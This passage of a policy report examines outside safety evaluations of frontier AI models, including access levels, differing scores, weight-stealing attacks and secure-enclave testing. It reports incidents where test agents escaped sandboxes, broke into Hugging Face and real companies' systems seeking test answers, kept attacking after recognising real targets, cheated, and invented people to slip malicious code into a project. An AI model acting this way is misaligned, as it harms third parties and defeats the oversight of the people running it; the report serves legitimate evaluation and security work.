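| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | UK Institute | Not given | Hacking similar to Mythos 5, modestly worse | Consistent |
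| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | METR | API, visible reasoning, internal information, 10 business days | Strong on one research task; judgement below expert level | Same conclusion, with a difference about the trend |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | API, 10 business days | Preliminary test of its effect on AI research | Consistent, according to Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | METR | API, some internal information | Clear step up on tasks with checkable answers | METR refers readers to its later, deeper study |

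The Opus 5 entry is one of the clearer matches. Anthropic had said that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5). The Institute's finding covered only hacking, but it is consistent with Anthropic's claim (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 5*).

### How much the agreement proves

The evaluators usually reached the same broad conclusion as the developer, often using the developer's own data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 prints METR's findings in full. METR relied mainly on benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and a staff interview, all provided by Anthropic. The scores covered 212 benchmarks, and METR added three tasks of its own. Its agreement with Anthropic is therefore only partly independent.

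Anthropic and METR also agreed less than the summary suggests. Anthropic wrote that the model's ability to speed up its research was in line with current trends and that METR's findings were consistent with this. METR did conclude that the model probably couldn't run research projects lasting several weeks on its own. But it also found signs of an above-trend increase in some research skills on a task based on a competition to train a small language model quickly, though it added that Anthropic might have trained its models on similar tasks. On Anthropic's internal test of diagnosing past engineering problems, the same model scored slightly below Opus 5. Someone who saw only one of these tests could easily misjudge the trend.

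Developers also have some control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. OpenAI's sample contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and requires written approval before an evaluator publishes. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

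Developers could use these rights to hide disagreements, but they haven't hidden all of them. In the post that OpenAI approved, METR wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Anthropic also published METR's suspicion that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much Mythos Preview helped them. The staff had reported being, on average, about four times as productive as without AI, although Anthropic put the overall gain in research progress below a factor of two.

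Another reason for the broad agreement is that neither side had hard enough tests. The 38 tasks METR chose for Mythos 5 did not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities. GPT-5.5 did so well on OpenAI's professional hacking challenges that OpenAI didn't run them on the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. An outsider could not have reproduced that survey, even with full access to the weights.

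METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used public models and describe the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations the models designed were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results, which required only public access, support METR's pre-release finding that Mythos 5.1 was weaker on tasks that need judgement.

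### When the numbers differ

GPT-5.5 has at least four different scores for carrying out a long cyberattack without help:

| Tester | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scenarios passed, out of 15 | 93% |
| Irregular | Scenarios solved, out of 11 | 64% |
| Irregular | Average success rate on the same scenarios | 26% |
| UK Institute | Attempts that finished one 32-step attack | 10% |

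Much of this gap comes from the counting rule. OpenAI passes a scenario if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would pass that test with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

The tasks differ in difficulty too. The Institute estimated that its simulated attack on a corporate network would take an expert 20 hours. Missing access is a poor explanation for the differences in scores, because the Institute had a version of the model with reduced refusals and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. All four scores are compatible with OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.5 was High but not Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI reserves Critical for a model that can, for example, attack well-defended targets on its own with new methods, and the Institute's network had no active defences.

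Chance also makes comparisons between models unreliable. GPT-5.4 never finished the Institute's simulation, but a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time. On the Institute's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% within five attempts and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, with margins of error of about 13 and 20 percentage points. These rates are consistent with GPT-5.5 solving 19 of 21 tasks and GPT-5.4 solving 15. With so few tasks, one team could easily measure a large improvement and another a marginal one.

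Evaluators sometimes get the wrong version of a system. The Institute's experts needed six hours to develop their attack on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards. The Institute couldn't verify the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied for checking had a configuration fault. OpenAI says the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing. Access to activations and gradients wouldn't have solved the problem, because the fault was in the set-up OpenAI sent.

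SecureBio tested checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, and it planned to rerun its tests. METR compared Mythos 5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. This may overstate the improvement, because Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint was much weaker at hacking than the later version.

Access to the model changed an outside result most clearly in SecureBio's DNA-screening task, which only the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol would attempt. OpenAI had already rated an earlier model, GPT-5.5, as High in biology and turned on the matching safeguards, so the result did not conflict with its own assessment.

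More access to records has had a bigger effect. On September 22, 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 stated that the company's measures showed no sustained doubling of its pace of development due to AI. Anthropic had also described Mythos Preview's jump in capability as a one-time event that raised the whole trend line. In a later study inside the company, METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled from an earlier level. METR found a lasting change more plausible because it had scores for unreleased models. Some of the difference may come from the extra weeks of data.

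### Open-weight models as a comparison

Anyone can download an open-weight model, train away its refusals, fine-tune it and read its activations. If outside evaluators usually agree with developers because their access is limited, those with the weights should find higher capabilities than developers report. Checking this requires a developer's figure for comparison, which many developers of open models have not published.

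Three of the fifteen reports on METR's list had no company involvement, and all three covered Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Bowen and colleagues found that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, which makes Qwen, had published dangerous-capability results by early 2025. METR therefore gave the public new information but had no published claim to confirm or overturn.

CAISI's work has the same limit. According to Hurel and colleagues, the US government gave it a stronger national-security focus in 2025, including looking for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI. That September, CAISI published an evaluation that found three DeepSeek models behind the best American models, especially at software engineering and hacking. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is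 strong evidence of weak safeguards, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek had underestimated what its models could do.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a better comparison because OpenAI fine-tuned the model for biology and hacking and published the results. SecureBio got broadly similar results when it tested the fine-tuned version, but OpenAI had done the training itself, so the match doesn't show whether another team could have trained the model to do more.

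Academic fine-tuning experiments on Llama models by Che and colleagues and by Bowen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is good at recovering capabilities that safeguards or unlearning have hidden, but less reliable at pushing a model beyond what it could already do. Neither experiment was a full attempt to build a dangerous model, and both used fairly old models.

There is little evidence that full access produces higher estimates than careful developers report, but the public record is too thin to rule this out. Suppose that testing without refusals would overturn one in five developer conclusions. Outsiders who tested three models that way would still agree with the developer on all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Fine-tuning by outsiders is rarer still, and none of the pre-release tests of closed models in the table used it.

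### What developers would have to publish

The most useful addition would be results from the same outside test at two levels of access. CAISI and the UK Institute both had a launch version of GPT-5.5 and one with reduced refusals, but OpenAI did not report separate results for the two. CAISI's experts switched to the second version whenever the first refused, so their hacking result combines both. Separate scores would let readers see how much capability the refusals had hidden. Developers could make a similar comparison for fine-tuning by giving one team a tuning API and publishing its scores before and after tuning.

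Developers and evaluators would also need to share at least one test. The evaluator should run it on the same model snapshot, with the same scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and counting rule. The developer should then publish the result for each task, because a pass rate of 93% could come from a model that always succeeds or from one that usually needs several tries. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public test of attacks on web applications, because of infrastructure problems. An evaluator who ran all 40 could get a different score from the same model even if neither side made an error.

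Developers also have to describe their tests accurately. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI rules out High capability in AI self-improvement for "GPT-5.4 Thinking", the previous model, apparently because someone left in the old wording. Anthropic corrected its Mythos 5 system card, which had described a grading change for BenchCAD, an engineering-design benchmark, that was not yet used in the published runs. BenchCAD doesn't measure a dangerous capability, and both errors look accidental. But an outsider trying to reproduce the results from the text could waste days on a mismatch that the developer could quickly explain.

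Evaluators also need to repeat their tests on the released model, so developers should say which snapshot each outsider used and keep it available. They should publish the dates of access, what the evaluator asked for and what the developer refused. METR has contributed to two standards for this kind of reporting. STREAM covers developers' own chemical and biological tests, and AEF-1 covers outside evaluations.

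Finally, a developer could say before the outside test what score would change its decision. For example, OpenAI set a 50% accuracy threshold for one protein-binding test. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, so an outsider would have to find a very large error to change the conclusion. For most of the outside tests in the table, neither side published a threshold. Without one, an evaluator can report a higher score than the developer expected, and both can still call the findings consistent.

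## What can go wrong when deeper access is granted

Each additional evaluator with access creates another opportunity for theft or accident. Until recently, people worried mainly about competitors, criminals and dishonest evaluators. In the summer of 2026, models being tested for hacking ability broke into real organisations' systems, and most precautions against theft would not have prevented these break-ins.

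### Stealing or copying the model

A developer can't take back a copy of a model's weights the way it can cancel a password. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA language model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, weights included, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors combined with weak protection. The case shows how easily weights spread once outsiders hold them, although Meta had shared LLaMA much more widely than a developer would share a model for a safety test. Hurel and colleagues describe no leak of weights through a dangerous-capability evaluator, but this is weak reassurance because evaluators of closed models have rarely, if ever, held the weights.

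Someone with only query access can also copy much of a model's ability by training another model on a large number of its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through the ordinary API. Giving an evaluator the same answers as a customer adds little to this danger, but raw chains of thought and token probabilities contain more information and would probably make copying easier. Developers can make distillation harder by capping the number of queries, though the caps also limit evaluators.

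Token probabilities can also reveal details of a model's architecture. To score each possible next token, a language model multiplies an internal list of d numbers, h, by a matrix W that has one row per token:

scores = W h

Access to a model's output scores can expose some of its weights. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens produces 100,000 scores for each prompt, but it computes them all by multiplying just d numbers by a weight matrix W, where d is the model's width. Someone who collects the scores for more than d prompts will find that only d of the lists are linearly independent, which reveals d. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this fact to recover all of W, up to some symmetries, for two small OpenAI models at a cost of less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its matrix would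 cost under $2,000.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracts a model's final layer using ordinary paid API access. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder, so an evaluator who asks for full token probabilities is asking for information that developers have deliberately restricted. But one layer is far from a working copy of the model, so the loss from leaking it would be mostly commercial.

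### What an evaluator could misuse or leak

An evaluator with access to a helpful-only model could use it to commit crimes, because the model won't refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to help carry out a cyberattack. Fine-tuning access creates a similar danger, since training can remove refusals. The models that most need this testing would also be the most useful to criminals.

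Even if an evaluator is honest, someone else could use their login. In the closest documented case, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that a small group from a private online forum was using Claude Mythos Preview. The group had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

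Whether this counts as a leak through an evaluator depends on that description. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), which also relies on Bloomberg, mentions only a contractor working with Anthropic and says the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of earlier ones. The group reportedly avoided using the model for hacking, and Anthropic said it had found no effect on its own systems. But the group apparently used one of the most tightly restricted models for two weeks before the news broke.

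Evaluators also produce dangerous information. When a team finds a reliable way around a model's safeguards, the instructions for doing so would be useful to an attacker, and a team that can examine the classifiers learns where they are weak. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several developers could accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Black-box access is enough to find weaknesses in safeguards, as the UK AI Security Institute's attack on GPT-5.5 showed.

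### The Access–Risk Matrix

The most systematic attempt to rate these dangers is the Access–Risk Matrix, which Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 for a RUSI taskforce. It crosses eight kinds of access with eight kinds of risk. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" that it contributes only a little. These are some of the ratings:

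| Kind of access | Model theft | Altering the model | Bypassing safeguards | Use for real harm | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | High | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
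| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk. They consider changing a model's internals the most dangerous kind, and queries and evaluation results the least dangerous overall. They also warn that stolen logins and accounts left open after a test make every other risk worse.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They are based on three online workshops and individual consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI developers. Most of the real examples come from settings other than evaluation, such as the case of a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets. Google funded the work, and a developer could benefit from a finding that outside access is dangerous. But Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions,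 so there is no obvious sign that the funding biased their conclusion.

Each rating in the matrix describes how much the access helps an attacker, not how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Queries are rated "high" for bypassing safeguards because jailbreaks work through queries. But every customer can already send queries, so letting an evaluator send them adds almost nothing to that risk.

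The "changing the internals" row also combines fine-tuning with full write access to the weights and safety controls, which is very different. Someone with full write access to the developer's own copy could plant a backdoor that affects every user. An evaluator who fine-tunes through an API would normally get a separate version that nobody else uses, so the "high" rating for altering the model is a poor guide to the risk of that arrangement. The "high" rating for bypassing safeguards still fits. Without this distinction, a developer could wrongly cite the matrix as a reason to refuse fine-tuning access.

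Hurel and colleagues considered only what people might do with access, whether deliberately or by mistake. They mentioned that a model might itself misbehave but left this out of their ratings, and two months later model misbehavior was the main problem.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a difficult benchmark of hacking ability. The models ran with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that protect the public product. They had no direct internet access but could install software through an internal service. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the models had exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to get online, and then broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

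OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later gave a fuller account. The agents were supposed to work separately but had been sharing discoveries through an improvised message board. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data, and gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI thinks the difficulty of the test was part of the cause. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they kept trying.

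The missing safeguards made a large difference. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and system prompt used in ChatGPT. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

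No outside evaluator took part, but one who runs a similar model with the same safeguards removed would need better isolation than OpenAI had.

### The faulty test environment at Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All three involved a test environment from Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-5.5.

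Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected because the two companies had misunderstood each other. The models therefore didn't have to escape from the environment to reach outside systems. The models were working on capture-the-flag challenges and treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

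The classifiers and the usual monitoring were off, but the models still had their safety training, which didn't reliably stop them. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real but carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic thinks newer models may behave better, but warns that three isolated cases can't establish this.

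The failure occurred in only six runs, or about one in 23,500. But developers run these tests so often that even rare failures will eventually happen. The earliest case was in April. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything.

OpenAI reported that one of its models had broken into a real website during a test in the same environment. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Meta model breached another company, and Irregular called the cause the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". One evaluator's error had therefore affected models from three developers. Irregular paused the evaluations and added safeguards. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it also plans a paper on how to run such tests securely.

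Anthropic wrote the prompt and Irregular supplied the environment, but neither checked that the two matched. The main lesson for outsiders is that a developer giving them a model without safeguards should settle in advance who verifies the isolation and who watches the runs.

### The UK institute's open internet test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access in a cybersecurity test and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 4, 2026) explains that it allowed internet access because capable human attackers have it. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

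Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but acknowledged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

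AISI had misconfigured some of the prompts, which made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the permitted scope. But agents also went outside that scope in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

The behaviour began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team saw unusual data leaving the institute's systems, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. AISI found the problem much faster than Anthropic found the one at Irregular, though nobody was watching the runs live in either case.

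AISI's rate of roughly one Mythos 5 run in five is far higher than Anthropic's one in 23,500, but the two aren't comparable. Anthropic counted break-ins across a huge variety of runs, while AISI counted every unauthorised action on one hard challenge with an open connection. AISI's figure is probably the better guide for an evaluator planning a similar test, but it comes from only 43 runs.

### The depth of access mattered less than the connection

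The danger in these incidents came from a capable agent with tools, a hard goal, few safeguards and a route to the internet, not from access to activations, gradients or weights. An evaluator who reads a model's activations while it answers biology questions on a sealed machine has much deeper access than AISI had, yet creates far less danger of this kind. The usual access levels are therefore a poor guide to the risk that a model will attack someone during a test.

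Access to raw chains of thought helps evaluators interpret the results of a dangerous test, and it could also make the test safer. OpenAI's monitors work by reading the chain of thought, so an evaluator who sees only a model's actions would have less warning that an agent was about to leave its permitted scope.

### How much the precautions would prevent

Charnock and colleagues argued in January 2026 that developers could probably manage the dangers of deeper access with methods from other industries. A developer can give evaluators temporary accounts that expire automatically and reach only what the task requires. It can also screen the evaluators, record what they do, bind them with contracts, and keep sensitive material in a controlled room or computing environment. This is a strong reply to the fear of theft, because banks and drug companies already let outsiders examine valuable secrets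 under such rules.

These safeguards would not have prevented every incident in 2026. Vetting would not have kept out AISI, which was a trusted government partner. Time limits would not have stopped the group that reached Mythos Preview on the model's first day. A login tied to a physical security key might have stopped that group, unless the contractor's employee was helping willingly. Isolation would have prevented the incidents at Irregular and AISI, but OpenAI's models escaped an environment OpenAI had designed to contain them. Evaluators therefore also need live monitoring, so that someone can stop a test when isolation fails.

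Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the incidents. It had resumed them by the end of August under new conditions, listed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, evaluators must run the model without internet access, check the isolation before every test, and confirm that the task is solvable. The prompt must state what the model may not do, and a monitor must watch the model's reasoning and actions and end any run that breaks the rules. Anthropic follows the same rules itself. It admitted that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

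Developers run the same tests internally, and keeping outsiders away would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Insiders can steal secrets too. There may also be more incidents inside companies than the public knows about. Willison (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, writes that Google knew in July of three cases in which its model had got into real companies' systems, and disclosed them only when the newspaper asked. Google said that the model had ended each intrusion after detecting that the company was real, and had caused no harm.

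This reply is a good defence against the charge that outsiders are unusually careless, but each new evaluator still adds risk. If ten evaluators each had an independent 2% chance of a serious accident in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one accident would be about 18%. A developer can reduce this risk by having evaluators share one well-tested environment, but a flaw in it would then affect all of them, as happened at Irregular.

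The new precautions may also cause tests to understate what a model could do, because a model in a sealed environment can't download a tool or look up a known flaw, while a real attacker's model can. AISI is building finer network controls to keep some of that realism, and Anthropic will consider internet access for a particular test if the evaluator can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds. Checking the isolation and setting up live monitoring also take time. Unless developers allow more time, small evaluators will have to use much of their access to make the test safe.

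## Ways to give deep access without handing over the model

An evaluator can examine a model's internals without holding a copy that someone could steal. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and run the evaluator's tests there, or both sides can use hardware that neither can look inside. These methods differ in what each side must reveal and in how well they work on today's largest models. They mainly protect secrets, so a test of a hacking agent still needs isolation and live monitoring.

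### From structured access to running any program on the model

In 2022 the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane described structured access as an alternative to publishing a model. People would use the model through an interface that permits some operations and blocks others, while the developer keeps the weights. He mainly wanted to keep dangerous capabilities away from the public. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager studied what outside researchers would need from such an interface. Charnock and colleagues cite that study to support the claim that an interface can offer some grey-box and white-box tools without exposing the weights.

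The "de facto white-box" access that Casper and colleagues proposed goes furthest. The evaluator writes a program, such as one that uses gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. The developer runs it on the model and returns the results. The evaluator can run any process this way but can't copy the weights.

The developer has to enforce that last condition, because a malicious program could write the weights into its results. The developer can limit how much data comes out. If a model fills a terabyte and the limit is 100 megabytes a day (both figures are invented), copying the whole model would take about 27 years, but copying its final layer, which might fill only a gigabyte, would take ten days. The developer therefore also has to read the program before running it, which requires skilled staff.

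### Research interfaces that expose chosen internals

A research API is a narrower version that offers a fixed list of operations. The evaluator can send a prompt and request the activations at one layer, or have the server steer the model in some direction and return its answer. Even one layer is useful, since several techniques, including sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, need only layer-specific information (Tlaie and Farrell).

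Raw activations can give away weights. Suppose the API returned both the final activations, h, and the token scores that the model gets by multiplying h by the matrix W. An evaluator could send d different prompts, where d is the length of h, and arrange the activations as the columns of a matrix H and the scores as the columns of a matrix S. As long as the columns of H are linearly independent,

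S = WH, so W = SH⁻¹

This recovers the layer exactly. The attack by Carlini and colleagues, which used only the scores, left some ambiguity about W.

The developer can expose much less by returning a summary instead of raw activations. For a 1,000-token prompt, a layer with 10,000 activations per token produces 10 million numbers. If the evaluator uploads a probe direction, the server can return a single number, the probe's average score over the prompt. An evaluator who tried 10,000 well-chosen directions on the same prompt could still work out its average activations, so the developer would also need to cap the number of directions.

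With a research API, the developer sees the evaluator's prompts and directions, which reveals what the evaluator is looking for. Running the model costs little more than usual, and most of the expense goes to building the interface and reviewing unusual requests. The technique is fairly mature. Researchers already use the tool NNsight to run experiments on the internals of open models hosted elsewhere, and Anthropic steers its own models for its system cards. But developers haven't yet made such interfaces a normal part of outside evaluations. The "steerable endpoints" that Apollo Research wants would be a small first version.

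### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

For fine-tuning, the evaluator uploads training examples, the developer's servers train a private version of the model, and the evaluator queries that version. The developer doesn't need to store a complete second model. A common method, low-rank adaptation, freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + AB

If the weight matrix W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights. If A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows, the correction contains only 320,000. The developer can load the correction for one evaluator's requests and delete it afterwards, which matters because a correction trained on dangerous biology is itself dangerous.

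The evaluator sees only the tuned model's answers, while the developer receives the training data, which may include expert answers on hazardous subjects and hints about the test. An evaluator with classified material might be unable to use this method.

Fine-tuning is the easiest kind of deep access to provide, because developers already sell it to customers for some models. For dangerous-capability tests, they would also have to lift their filters on training data. Training a low-rank correction to the weights may be less effective than retraining all of them, so an evaluator should ask which method the developer uses.

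### Supervised rooms

The developer can also have the evaluator work on site, in a secure room on a machine with no outside connection, and have staff check whatever leaves the room. Charnock and colleagues borrow precautions from other industries that suit this arrangement, such as escorts for visitors. Hurel and colleagues propose combining technical measures with procedures and contracts, and making the developer, the evaluator or both responsible for each.

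Evaluators working in a room at the developer's office can run almost any test, including ones that use activations and gradients, without a new interface. They can also ask staff questions. But the developer owns the machine and could see everything the evaluators do on it, including secret test questions. Each visit also takes staff time, and few evaluators can move there for several weeks.

Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation "the preferred but currently unfeasible format" in March 2025. Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI have since shown that a developer can accommodate a few trusted evaluators, although they focus more on records, staff and alignment than on measuring dangerous capabilities. Scaling up is harder, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside scrutiny will need scalable technical infrastructure and simpler bureaucracy.

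### How an enclave keeps both sides' secrets

When an evaluator uses a research API, remote fine-tuning or a supervised room, its tests pass through the developer's systems. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluations have to protect both parties. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the evaluator wants to keep its questions out of the developer's training data.

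A secure enclave can let a developer give evaluators deep access without handing over the model. It is a protected area of a processor whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip to support this, which made it possible to run language models in an enclave at a useful speed.

The parties also need proof of what the enclave is running, which they get through a process called attestation. As the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of each layer of software, from the start-up code to the evaluation program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the input changes. The chip signs the hashes with a built-in key, and each party can check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software it approved.

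### A secret test and secret weights

Suppose an evaluator has written 200 unpublished questions about dangerous biology, and a developer has a helpful-only model that it won't let off its premises. (The case is invented, but the steps follow those in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) and in OpenMined's 2024 pilot.)

1. The two sides write the evaluation program together and try it out on stand-ins, such as a small public model and some made-up questions.
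2. Both sides read the program and approve it. They agree that the only output will be the number of correct answers.
3. One side rents the enclave from a cloud company and starts it. The host can switch the enclave off but gets no other special privilege.
4. Each side asks for a signed certificate and checks that the approved software is running.
5. The developer sends its weights to the enclave through an encrypted channel, and the evaluator sends the questions and the answer key.
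6. The program decrypts everything inside the enclave, runs the model, marks the answers and releases a score of, say, 118 out of 200.
7. The enclave shuts down and erases what it held.

The developer never sees the questions, and the evaluator never sees the weights. The score can leak very little of either, because it has only 201 possible values and so contains at most log₂ 201 ≈ 7.7 bits of information. A terabyte of weights contains 8 trillion bits.

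### What the score still doesn't prove

The certificate shows that the agreed program ran, but not that it got the best performance out of the model. Elicitation normally takes many rounds of reading transcripts and fixing problems, and here nobody can read a transcript. If the model stopped early or a tool broke, both sides would see only a low score. They could let the evaluator read the transcripts, but full transcripts of a helpful-only model would be dangerous if leaked and would make the model easier to copy. As a compromise, the program could count refusals, empty answers and tool errors, and report those totals with the score.

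The developer also can't check the questions, so it could not find out if 30 of the 200 had wrong answers in the key. It might reasonably refuse to delay a release over a test it has never seen. The two sides could agree on a third party to inspect the questions, or the evaluator could reveal a random sample afterwards.

Secrecy about the code is another weak point. *Double Blind Evals* allows each side to upload partly redacted code, since the code that runs a model can reveal the model's design. The evaluator can confirm that the hidden code hasn't changed but can't see what it does. In principle, the hidden code could make the model perform worse on questions that look like a biology test.

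The two sides should also agree on how to count runs. An evaluator could run the test ten times and publish only the highest score, and a host that disliked how the test was going could switch the enclave off. A log of every start, failure and result would expose both.

Agents are harder to test in an enclave. After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic began to require a monitor that watches an agent's reasoning and actions during outside cyber tests. A person can't do that if the enclave hides the test from the developer and the model's reasoning from the evaluator. The monitor would have to be a program inside the enclave that both sides approve in advance and that can stop the run. A biology question set needs much less supervision, so it is a better place to start.

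### Pilots with real evaluators

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early test that the non-profit OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. GPT-2, a small and very old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions.

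Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the GPU enclave itself at under 5%, based on other work. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that two organisations can agree on a joint computation quickly. But the test used only five questions to GPT-2, so it is almost no guide to the time or cost of a serious evaluation, where reviewing the code would take far longer. The evaluator could also see the model's whole architecture, which a developer of a closed model wouldn't accept.

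Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 with tests that hid the model's weights from the evaluators and the prompts and answers from Google. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the tests, which ran on a Gemini Flash-Lite model in enclaves on Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluation organisation AVERI used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts.

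This time both sides had something real to protect. The method worked for a proprietary model, but Flash-Lite is a light model, and Google had far more capable ones by then. Isaac and colleagues also present the main benefit as keeping test questions out of training, which is different from finding the most a model can do.

Google owned both the model and the cloud it ran on. The enclave's encryption should keep the cloud operator out, but an attacker with physical access to the machine has the best chance of breaking it. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which proposes running safety benchmarks in trusted hardware so that users can verify the results, acknowledges that the method depends on the hardware's makers. It cites BadRAM, an attack that used tampered memory modules to defeat AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor technology used in the 2024 pilot. AMD responded with firmware updates. For classified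 questions or the most valuable weights, a cloud company with no stake in the result would be a better host than either party.

Other organisations are developing the same tools. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data. Irregular and Anthropic have published a joint design for running models under this kind of hardware protection, mainly to secure the weights and users' data. A developer that already runs its models in enclaves for its own protection could also let outside evaluators test them there at little extra cost.

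### How to know it is the same model

An outside evaluator's result is useful only if it applies to both the model the developer described and the one the public uses. Evaluators have usually had to trust the developer about which model they are testing, but a provider can change the hidden system prompt, shorten the model's reasoning, or serve a compressed version to save money.

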